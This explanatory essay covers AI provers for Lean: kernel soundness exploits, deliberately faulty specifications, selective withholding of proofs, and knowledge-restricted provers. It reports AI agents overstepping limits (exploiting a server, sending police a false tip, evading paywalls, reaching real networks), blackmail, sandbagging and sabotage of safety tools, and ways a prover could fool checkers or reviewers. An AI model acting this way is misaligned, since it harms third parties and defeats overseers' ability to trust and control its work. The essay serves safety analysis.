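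A soundness bug in a kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that one such bug makes every statement provable, because it yields a proof of False, a contradiction from which every other statement follows. Such bugs are rare, but Lean's developers fixed five in under eight weeks in the summer of 2026, four in the kernel and one in the runtime beneath it. AI helped people find or exploit all five, according to release notes from Lean (2026) and a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

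| Date of fix | Who found the bug | Would another check have stopped a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, the recommended procedure with comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar | Not always: one proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda |
| 14 September | OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 14 September | OpenAI, with internal models | Not nanoda, but probably Lean4Lean |
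| 14 September (runtime) | OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, any kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

The bug from 28 July had already produced a false result. Three days before the fix, Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers that is nearly a century old. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda accepted it. According to the Lean project, one proof can exploit both a bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in the second checker.

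This weakens the usual case for checking a proof twice. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and their faults are unrelated. Both would accept only one in 100 million. That calculation works for proofs that are wrong by accident, but a prover that searches for faults can look for one in each checker and then write a single proof that uses both. More checkers still make this harder, especially if their designs differ. Nanoda missed one of the September bugs. Lean4Lean probably didn't have that bug, but it is written in Lean, so it may have been exposed to the runtime bug.

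The Lean project notes that the September bugs all need a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But a prover can learn to construct such inputs without any hostile aim, because training that rewards accepted proofs gives a proof that exploits a bug the same reward as a real one. ARIA identifies this kind of training as a source of pressure on proof checkers. A prover that started from random weights and trained only on Lean would put the same pressure on them.

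ARIA proposes verifying the kernel itself. Candle, a kernel for the older proof assistant HOL Light, has a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. Nobody has done the same for a Lean kernel fast enough for large projects, though Carneiro found and fixed one soundness bug while verifying parts of a Lean checker. A team can also store its proofs and recheck them all after each kernel fix. This exposes any proof that relied on the bug, but by then the software may have been in use for months.

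Some Lean proofs also rely on more than the kernel. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves how many multiplications are needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices of single bits. To save time, the proof uses compiled programs for some very large checks, and Lean accepts their results without a kernel check. Relying on the proof therefore also means trusting Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. In a small demonstration, an out-of-date compiled library made Lean accept a proof of False. Running a separate kernel over the main proof would not repeat the compiled checks. The paper also describes a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check. A team that distrusts its prover could insist on proofs of that kind.

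Even a perfect kernel leaves one assumption, which *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) identifies precisely. Take a safety statement of this form:

for every input x and every step s, program P does not violate the rule on input x at step s

Suppose a theory T, such as Lean's logic, proves that a program P never breaks a safety rule, but P does break it on some input x₀ at step s₀. Anyone can confirm this by running P on x₀ for s₀ steps, and T can also prove the result of that finite calculation. T then proves both that P never breaks the rule and that it does, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, every safety statement of this form that it proves is true.

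By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, as Lean's logic does. A different theory can prove it, but then someone has to trust that theory. In practice this is a small worry. Lean's logic is only slightly stronger than the set theory mathematicians usually use as a foundation, so a contradiction in it would affect far more than software safety. The guarantee is much more likely to fail because of an ordinary programming mistake in the checker.

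### A model that writes both the specification and the proof

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tests which errors a kernel catches by planting errors in formal models of a game. The Lean procedure rejected all 12 invalid proof certificates, nine of which would have supported conclusions that are false in the game. It also caught all three reversed bounds and all three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of a model. But it missed the errors planted in the model's rules, as well as theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model.

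Automatic audits can find some bad statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool that looks for theorems with contradictory conditions, such as "x is below zero and x is above zero". A similar audit flagged all six empty theorems in the game experiment. These tools can detect a theorem with no content, but not a meaningful theorem about the wrong thing.

People make such mistakes by accident, as they did in the specifications for half of CLEVER's problems. A model with bad aims could write the same faulty specification on purpose, and the kernel would treat it the same way. For example, the rule that a revoked device gets no new keys could come from a careless translator or from one that deliberately let the thief keep access.

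Deliberate errors are harder for people to catch, though. Suppose two reviewers each miss one flaw in five. If their misses are independent, together they miss one in 25. This assumes that flaws occur without regard to what reviewers notice. A model that understands its reviewers can choose a kind of flaw that both tend to miss, so the second review adds little. It could also avoid flaws that the usual tests would reveal.

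The risk is greatest when one model writes the specification, the program and the proof. It can choose a program first and then write a specification that the program meets. The proof will then almost certainly pass the kernel's check, but this gives little evidence that the program does what the user wanted. Training that rewards finished proofs can lead a model to settle for an easier requirement, even without bad intent.

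A fixed specification removes most of this freedom, but a model that also writes the program keeps some of it. A control program could satisfy every rule about keys and still send an outsider a list of who connects to whom, if no rule forbids it. When the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the prover cannot add such behavior, and any valid proof of the fixed statement is as good as any other.

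The natural remedy is for people to approve the formal statement before the prover sees it, and for comparator to guard against later substitution. ARIA also requires its cybersecurity teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and gives the attacking team full access to their work throughout the build. These measures prevent a dishonest prover from changing what the guarantee means.

But if a general model drafted the statement, that model's training still matters, and a restricted prover used later cannot correct errors in the statement.

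### What an agent can do before the proof exists

The argument that a prover's training doesn't matter because proofs are easy to check applies to a prover that only receives a statement and returns a file. But many current provers are agents that run commands on a computer, sometimes thousands of them before submitting a proof. These commands take effect immediately, and the kernel can't undo them when it later checks the proof.

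In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

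Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive but, in Anthropic's words, "did not rule out form submissions". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

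Anthropic classed most of the cases as "persistence", which could easily arise in writing proofs too, though that is a very different task from filling in web forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), persistence means that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Developers want a prover to keep trying after a hundred failures. Suppose it needs the exact wording of a hardware manual that the publisher sells. A persistent agent with web access might find a way to get the manual without paying, and the proof it then wrote could still be valid.

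Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact. It considers them much less severe than four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models were taking part in hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

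The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in tests where it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. These rates don't carry over to proof writing, because the task was to break into a network and the developer's usual cyber safeguards were off.

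In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had hidden evidence or pursued a separate plan. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. An agent can therefore do unauthorised things simply because it persists in trying to finish its task, and a developer could also produce that persistence by training a prover on mathematics alone.

Even compiling a proof can have side effects, because a Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean processes it. This feature is useful to honest users, but it means that a team compiling a stranger's proof may also be running the stranger's code. This is one reason to compile untrusted proofs in a sandbox.

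A sandbox is also the main answer to the broader objection. A prover needs much less access than a web agent. It can work offline in one folder with a local copy of Lean's library, though it then can't search the web. Two of ARIA's suggested cybersecurity targets, the output checks and the permission system for agents, would provide machine-checked versions of such limits. ARIA assumes that an attacker may take over the agent, and writes that "the goal is not to make the agent benign".

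The evidence so far suggests that confinement works well when people set it up correctly, but that they often make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of the company's recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach off-limits outside systems. The search did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before the command runs, and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

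### Selective failure

A prover that returns nothing gives the checker nothing to reject. Silence after a long search has several possible explanations:

- The statement is false, and nobody has yet found the input that breaks the rule.
- The statement is true, but Lean's logic cannot prove it.
- A proof exists but is too hard to find within the budget.
- The prover found a proof, or could have found one, and withheld it.

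The kernel's output is the same in all four cases, so Fiducia's team could not have used it to determine which case applied to their unfinished Rocq proof.

Selective failure means failing on purpose at chosen tasks while doing well on the rest. A few such failures are almost impossible to detect from success rates. Suppose a prover normally fails at 5% of its tasks, and ten proofs matter far more to the project than the others. If it withholds two of the ten, the team sees two failures. An honest prover would fail at least twice in ten about 9% of the time, so two failures are a little suspicious at most. But important proofs are often harder than average. If an honest prover fails at 20% of them, it will fail at least twice in ten 62% of the time.

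A prover can do harm by withholding a proof, because of how people respond. A team near the end of a six-week build may release the program without the proof. Or it may try a weaker specification, and if the prover then succeeds, the team will probably accept it. In this way, a prover could influence the specification without writing any of it.

AI companies take the possibility of this kind of behaviour seriously. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic defined "sabotage" as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. According to SOFX, a later Anthropic report lists eight ways this could happen, including "diffuse sandbagging on safety research", which means deliberately doing such research badly in many small ways. Proving that critical software is safe is similar to safety research.

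Some experimental evidence suggests that models can develop such habits. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do either, which the paper links to reward hacking. Models in actual use have given less cause for concern. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found no sandbagging, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the results. However, a monitor can miss sandbagging that looks like ordinary failure.

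Models also hold back correct answers for no apparent purpose. SOFX describes "answer thrashing", in which a model being trained on mathematics questions worked out that one answer was correct but, after repeated loops of confused-looking reasoning, gave another. A team could easily mistake answer thrashing in a prover for sabotage, or the reverse.

The simplest reply is a strict rule of "no proof, no deployment", under which a prover that produces no proof can cause delay but cannot get an unsafe program approved. The rule protects less well when the new program would replace something worse, because a company waiting for a verified control program keeps running its unverified one, with whatever bugs it contains.

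Using several provers protects against withheld proofs better than using several checkers protects against soundness bugs. A false proof has to fool every checker to be accepted, but a true statement needs a valid proof from only one prover, even if the others withhold theirs. Using several provers helps less if they all withhold the same proofs, which is more likely when companies train them on much the same text and in similar ways. A team can also mix in important-looking tasks that it knows are provable, and watch for unexpected failures.

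ARIA acknowledges the underlying problem in its open question about how far its leverage from AI depends on the models' alignment and reliability. This is compatible with its sentence about speed and trust, because a team can be certain of every proof it receives and still depend on the prover for how many it receives and which ones.

### Which risks come from general knowledge

Attacks on the proof checker would be a danger with any strong prover, so removing history, politics and psychology from the training data would not make Lean any safer. Finding a soundness bug takes skill in logic and programming, and a prover trained only on mathematics and code would have plenty of both. Its training data might even include the source code of Lean's kernel.

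Restricting the prover's training would reduce the risk of only some side effects. A prover that had never learned ordinary English could not have written a plausible police tip. Nor could it have pressured a person to approve its actions, as models did in AISI tests reported by KRDO. But it could still exploit a flaw in a server, because that depends on knowledge of software, so a team would still need the sandbox.

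Selective failure depends on whether the prover can identify which tasks matter. A general model can often infer from names and comments that a file belongs to a payment system or a power station. A restricted prover would be much less able to do so. A team using a general model can get part of the same benefit by replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones before giving it a statement to prove, but the model may still recognize a well-known protocol from its structure. Neither measure prevents a prover from failing at random, or from giving up whenever a proof is long.

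Pretraining on web text may also give a model bad aims it would otherwise lack. Anthropic believes that Claude's earlier attempts at blackmail in tests came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and concerned with its own survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A prover that was never trained on such text could not learn the behaviour from it. But withholding the text is not the only remedy, since Anthropic also says that newer versions of Claude, which are general models, no longer behave this way. Reward hacking can arise without web text, but it is an open question whether it would lead to wider sabotage in a prover that knew nothing about people.

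Deliberately distorting a specification depends most heavily on general knowledge, because the model has to know what the specification is for and what its reviewers will overlook. Drafting one honestly takes much of the same knowledge, so a restricted prover can do little to replace the general model that does the drafting. The restricted prover is best suited to finding proofs of fixed statements, where checking already gives the most protection. The restriction would add safety there mainly by making the prover less able to manipulate people and to recognise which proofs matter.

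## Provers trained without general knowledge: the proposal and the evidence

A prover that has learned nothing about people, computers or current events has little knowledge it could use to deceive or manipulate anyone. It would also struggle to plan anything outside mathematics, because planning requires some knowledge of the world. These are the main reasons for building a knowledge-restricted prover. They hold even if training gives the prover bad aims, and they don't depend on developers detecting those aims.

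The restriction is an extra precaution in case one of the four premises about checking fails. But it also removes any general knowledge that would help the prover find proofs. Developers have trained several provers with little or no general knowledge, which provides some evidence of how much this loss matters.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes up briefly in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue from a wiki that covered AI alignment. Alice repeatedly proposes restricted AIs, and Bob explains how each could get around its restrictions. Her first proposal is an AI that is sealed in a chamber on the Moon and only answers questions. Bob objects that it could manipulate whoever reads the answers. Alice replies, "we won't tell it about humans", and Bob says that the AI might deduce a great deal from its own code.

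Alice then stops trying to limit what the AI knows and limits its output instead. In her final design, people choose the theorems in advance, and the AI tries to prove them from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs only a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work. The dialogue gives little support to withholding knowledge from the AI, since the final design would be the same for an AI that had read the whole internet.

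In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a much fuller case for withholding knowledge of people, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. One of their arguments is that withholding it lets people review the AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system. If it knows nothing about how people judge designs, a design that looks good to reviewers is probably good, whereas an AI that has learned what reviewers approve of may have found a design that only looks good.

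Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose the AI understands its reviewers well enough that they approve 90% of its bad designs too. The chance that an approved design is good falls to 50%, the same as before the review.

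Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are less dangerous in a system that knows little about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the system's goal, the result is probably worse when the goal concerns human preferences than when it concerns puzzles. And a system with an accurate model of people already has most of what it needs to manipulate them. They also speculate that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, or might behave like an agent with its own goals.

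Their post mentions theorem proving only as an example of a hard task that doesn't depend on people. They ask for more practical research on AI without human models, but say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a training plan of this kind called STEM AI and refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for its benefits. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. STEM AI is broader than a prover, since Hubinger's examples include protein folding and nanotechnology, where no proof kernel can check the answer.

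Some plans for provable safety do not restrict the prover and rely instead on checking its proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using large language models to write code and eventually proofs, although they note that these models can already deceive and manipulate people. An AI may write the program and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines. Because they expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of dangerous equipment, they also propose secure hardware that will not operate without a valid proof.

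The 2024 paper that introduced guaranteed-safe AI combines the two approaches, since a checker would still examine every proof from its restricted prover.

### Knowledge that comes in with the training data

One objection is that mathematics and code contain a lot of information about the people who wrote them. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that mathlib, Lean's main library, contains more than 255,000 formal proofs. The files name their authors, theorems are named after mathematicians, and comments explain why someone chose one definition over another. Ordinary source code reveals much more, because programmers write login screens, payment systems and error messages for particular kinds of user. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

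Developers can remove part of this by deleting comments and replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones. Kripner and Straka's prover already trains on proofs in which a program has randomly renamed and reordered the assumptions. They did this to vary the training data, not to hide anything, but it suggests that a prover can learn without stable names. A more thorough solution is to generate all the training problems by machine, as Google DeepMind did for geometry.

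From data cleaned this way, a prover can probably learn more about computers than about people. It might infer from renamed library files that their authors like short proofs and general theorems, but it would be much harder to infer what frightens an administrator or which arguments would persuade one. A prover for software, however, needs knowledge of how programs run, and proofs about compiled code also require a formal model of the processor. It is therefore realistic to withhold knowledge of people and current events from a prover, but not to withhold knowledge of computers from one that works on software.

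When the reviewer is a proof kernel, knowledge of the kernel can help a prover get a bad proof accepted, but knowledge of people cannot. Applied to provers, Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent review would therefore be a reason to leave the kernel's source code, and published reports of its bugs, out of the training data. That material would be easy to leave out of a collection of formal proofs, but much harder to remove completely from a large collection of public code.

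### What a capable prover could work out for itself

Bob's reply about the AI's own code raises a different problem, which is that a sufficiently capable prover might infer things its developers left out. It could infer from a formal model of a processor that computers exist, and from a theorem about revoked keys that some parties are untrustworthy and might obtain someone else's key.

However, a prover needs evidence to infer anything, and developers control much of the evidence it receives. They can withhold its own code, which it doesn't need for writing proofs. It also can't work out from group theory which member of a review team approves changes without reading them. The objection is strongest for general facts, such as that someone chose the training problems and rewards correct answers. Those facts might be enough for a prover to behave differently when it expects a test, but they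 would be little help in manipulating a particular person.

Hubinger points out that a model that considers only science and mathematics could still build another model that considers other things. A prover that also writes programs has some room to do this, while one that only supplies proofs for existing programs has much less. Hubinger also expects that the most capable STEM models would, in the limit, have goals that conflict with those of people. He hopes that a model that never learned about humans would be less likely to act as an agent, which would make it easier to rule out such goals using transparency tools.

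Keeping general knowledge out of a prover can also conflict with human oversight. If people read a model's reasoning and reward the parts they like, the model learns about those people. A prover can avoid this because the kernel can supply the reward without human judgment. But training then rewards any proof that passes, whether or not the prover's reasoning is honest or readable.

### Whether a box that only proves theorems is useful

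Bob finally complains that Alice's box is safe but useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Bob replies that researchers in his own field, the theory of AI alignment, rarely know in advance which theorem they need, and that most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If the box could also suggest theorems, it could influence its users in much richer ways.

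This complaint is weaker for software, where a specification and a program together determine a huge number of things to prove. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 70,000 separate proof goals for about 10,000 lines of the seL4 operating-system core. The project's history contains about 140,000, because the engineers kept revising the code and its formal description. A prover that only proved such goals would save them a great deal of work.

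Asking the box for so many answers would slightly weaken its isolation. Each 0 or 1 can carry at most one bit, so 70,000 answers could carry at most 8,750 bytes, about three pages of text. To send a message this way, the prover would have to fail on thousands of goals it could have proved. Real projects also keep their proofs, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and might use them to train the next prover. These proofs leave far more room for hidden content than Alice's design does, although a prover that knows nothing about people would have little idea what to hide.

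The complaint still holds for the rest of the work. Kumar and Garrabrant say it is unclear how to turn a vague aim into a precise task without modelling people, and teams drafting specifications face the same difficulty. Hubinger adds that STEM AI couldn't research how to align other AIs with humans, because it would be safe only if it never thought about humans. It might even speed up the development of dangerous AI without making that AI safer.

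### Pretraining in GPT-f

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that human models might improve performance on many tasks. Experiments can test whether human models help a system find proofs.

Polu and Sutskever ran an early test at OpenAI, described in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). Their prover, GPT-f, was a language model with at most 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It worked in Metamath, a formal system in which every proof step substitutes terms into an axiom or an earlier theorem. The main Metamath library had about 38,000 theorems, which gave roughly three million proof steps for training.

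"Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving" compared models that had no pretraining with models pretrained on either general web text or WebMath. The web text had already been processed by OpenAI for GPT-3, while WebMath was made up of equal parts GitHub code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange. Pretraining helped substantially, and WebMath helped more than general web text. The best model proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out test set, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system.

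This result gives some support to both sides. The strictest restriction, training only on Metamath, made the prover worse. But the more useful pretraining was on mathematics and code, which is roughly what the proposal allows. WebMath still contained information about people, because Math StackExchange includes people explaining, correcting and occasionally arguing with each other.

The GPT-f experiment is old, and its models were too small to learn much from general text. A current frontier model may benefit from training on unrelated subjects in ways that GPT-f could not. Formal data was also scarce, which is when pretraining helps most.

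### AlphaGeometry and machine-made theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry avoided this scarcity by generating its own data. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions of the system. Each has a symbolic engine, which derives facts about a diagram from fixed rules, and a language model, which suggests new points to add when the engine gets stuck.

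A training example starts from a random diagram. Suppose it contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The engine finds that triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. A program then traces which parts of the diagram the proof used. The conclusion is about A, B and C only, but the proof also needed D. The example therefore teaches the language model to suggest D when it sees the problem without it. (A real engine could have a built-in rule for this simple case.)

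The original AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million machine-made examples and no human-written problems. Its deduction engine alone solved 14 of 30 selected problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the language model's suggestions raised the total to 25. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the engine has to derive every step.

AlphaGeometry 2 used a faster engine, a richer formal language and about 300 million theorems. For this version, Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, pretrained on public mathematics datasets, and fine-tuned it on the geometry data. They compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch, and the two did about equally well on 50 IMO problems. The pretrained model made better predictions early in training, but the two reached the same level after 200 billion tokens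 (fragments of text).

They also translated all the geometry data into English and trained a new model on it. Again, it performed the same as the model that had never seen an English sentence.

The two kinds of model suggested slightly different points. When Chervonyi and colleagues let the models share the facts they had proved during the search, the combination solved more problems than either kind alone. Pretraining therefore added some variety, even though it didn't make the individual model better. The researchers don't report how many of the final 42 solutions depended on pretraining.

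This comparison bears most directly on the proposal, but it is limited because the pretrained model's training data was mathematics, not the general web. It shows that mathematical pretraining was unnecessary once there was enough geometry data, but it doesn't measure what knowledge of people or current events might add. Such knowledge seems unlikely to help with geometry if mathematical pretraining did not.

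However, a pretrained model can replace a great deal of specialised data. InternGeometry, the system in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), started from a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters.

| System | Where its language model started | Geometry training examples | Solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2, engine only | No language model | None | 16 |
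| AlphaGeometry | Random weights | 100 million | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | Random weights and pretrained models | 300 million | 42 |
| InternGeometry | Pretrained model | 13,000 | 44 |

InternGeometry needed about 23,000 times fewer geometry examples than AlphaGeometry 2, though that count excludes its base model's pretraining data. It also had up to 256 attempts at each problem. Needing fewer examples may not matter to a team that can easily generate 300 million theorems, but it could determine whether the project is possible for a team that has only 13,000 examples.

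*The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) raises two further problems with AlphaGeometry's approach. Its training is specific to geometry, so a different subject would need a new formal language and a new training run. Extra data also brought diminishing gains. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 27 of the 50 problems after training on 200 million tokens, but needed more than 100 billion, about 500 times as many, to reach 38.

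### AlphaProof and the removal test

AlphaProof works in Lean, so it isn't limited to geometry. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three problems at that year's IMO, including the hardest one. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

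Google DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on mathematics and code. It also fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about one million informal mathematics problems into Lean. The prover then learned by reinforcement, using a version of AlphaZero, the algorithm that had mastered chess and Go. It searched for a proof or disproof of each formal problem, and the network trained on each one that Lean verified. During the contest, AlphaProof repeated this process on variations of the IMO problems until it found full solutions.

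The removal test gives different answers depending on when Gemini disappears. If it disappeared after training, AlphaProof could still prove any statement that someone wrote in Lean. If it had never existed, Google DeepMind would have needed another source for most of the training problems. The team behind the CLEVER benchmark took an average of 25 minutes to write each formal specification. At that speed, a million problems would take:

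1,000,000 × 25 minutes ≈ 417,000 hours

That is about 208 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Competition problems may be quicker to formalize than program specifications, but the project would still have been very different without a machine translator.

Gemini's translations did not have to be accurate, though. If Gemini dropped a condition from a problem, the result was usually still a valid exercise, and if the new statement was false, AlphaProof could learn by disproving it. Accurate translation matters much less for training than for a safety specification. AlphaProof therefore needed a large supply of varied, reasonably interesting statements more than it needed Gemini to understand what the original problems meant.

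Relatively little of Gemini's general knowledge could have reached the prover this way. AlphaProof received formal statements and found the proofs itself, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from a general model's plans. The finished AlphaProof fits the proposal's "mathematics and code" level fairly well, even though its development relied heavily on a general model. A developer who wanted to avoid that reliance would need another source of problems.

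### Provers that make up their own problems

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory, and needs no human problems or translator. A network that starts from random weights proposes statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. The training favors statements that the current prover can prove only with difficulty. Minimo comes very close to the strictest form of the proposal, since its only human input is the axioms and the system's design. However, its subjects are small, and it did not have to work with a library nearly as large as mathlib.

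It's unclear how far a prover could get by inventing its own exercises. There are infinitely many true statements, and most are useless, so the prover may become very good at mathematics that has no application in software. Problems chosen by humans steer training toward useful subjects, but the choice of subjects also carries information about people.

A prover can invent its own problems without being knowledge-restricted. STP, which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, also alternates between making conjectures and proving them, as *OProver* (2026) notes in its survey of training methods. But STP starts from a pretrained model, so its conjectures draw on that model's training data. The same loop could probably start from a restricted model, but the first conjectures would be much simpler and progress would be slower.

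### A from-scratch prover for Lean in 2026

The clearest recent test in Lean is NanoProof, which Kripner and Straka built at Charles University in Prague. They started from random weights and used an architecture based on nanochat, an open project for training small language models. They first trained the network on 10 billion tokens of web text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib. Finally, they trained it by having it attempt about 97,000 formal problems, many of them machine translations.

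NanoProof searches for a proof one step at a time. The network takes the statements that remain to be proved as input and generates several tactics, Lean runs each one, and the program discards any that fail. If a tactic splits a statement into cases, the prover can work on each case separately. The same network estimates how many more steps each branch needs, which helps guide the search.

Suppose a proof about the WireGuard control program from earlier sections uses induction to split the claim about keys into five cases, one per kind of event, and each case takes four more steps. The proof has 21 steps, but the reward is −5 because its longest branch has five. A proof with all 21 steps in a single branch would get −21. This encourages the prover to divide a problem into independent parts.

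On the test half of MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate problems, NanoProof solved 50.8% with up to 16 attempts per problem. Provers built on large pretrained models had solved almost all of the benchmark by then. But this gap doesn't show how much general knowledge helps. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, by Kripner and Straka's estimate, and AlphaProof is also fairly restricted. They call it an open question whether search with small models can match large general models with the same computing power.

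NanoProof also doesn't meet the strictest version of the proposal. It never trained on politics or psychology as subjects, but it did train on web pages about mathematics, which can include lessons, forum posts and biographies. Its practice problems also depended partly on machine translation. Kripner and Straka have released the data and training code, so another team could repeat the run without the web text and measure the difference.

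Their experience also supports the concern that restricted provers can exploit flaws in checkers. The interactive program they used to communicate with Lean accepted some invalid proofs. They fixed the problem and now export every proof as a separate Lean file for independent verification.

Most other recent work adds specialised training to a pretrained model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *daVinci-Prover* that proof-writing agents need strong mathematical skills before they learn to use Lean. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open general model, an intermediate stage of training on mathematics and on records of agents at work. This raised its average score on three benchmarks by 13.7 percentage points over the same model without that stage. The gain is consistent with the GPT-f result that mathematical data matters a great deal. But every model in the comparison had general pretraining, so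 the comparison can't show whether a prover could work without it.

Formal data can also be a first step toward a general model. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a network with random weights first trains only on formal derivations, predicting each next step from the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far. It trains on language afterwards. The network would be highly restricted at the end of the formal stage, but that stage is meant to help it learn other skills later.

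General models can write proofs in a new formal language without retraining, which a strictly formal prover might not be able to do. Xu and colleagues got unmodified general models to write proofs in Minilang, a language too new for the models' training data to include many examples. Minilang's commands resemble the steps of a written proof, and the models could draw on their training in ordinary mathematical argument. A prover trained only on Lean would probably need new training data for every change of language.

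### Filtering ordinary web text

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested the milder restriction, filtered web text. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject and left their performance on unrelated tasks about the same. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

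This is encouraging evidence that developers can leave a subject out of a model and keep it out. However, biological weapons are a narrow subject with a recognisable vocabulary, while almost everything people write contains information about people. A filter that removed all such information would leave very little web text. A realistic filter might remove material about persuasion, AI oversight and computer intrusion, leaving a prover that still understood ordinary English.

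The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompts. Restricting a prover's knowledge therefore means restricting its tools as well as its training data. A prover with web search can look up what its developers removed, and one that reads a company's emails for context will learn about the people who wrote them.

Filtering could be most useful for drafting specifications, which a strictly formal prover can't do. But Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers should either model people very well or not at all. A half-filtered assistant might misunderstand what its users want and still know enough about them to mislead them.

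### Real software

None of the learned provers described here has a published record of verifying production software. AlphaGeometry handles only geometry, AlphaProof became known for competition mathematics, and NanoProof's only reported test is MiniF2F. Competition problems are short, self-contained and designed to have an elegant solution. Software proofs often involve thousands of routine cases and use definitions that appear nowhere else, so success on competition problems is weak evidence that a prover can verify software.

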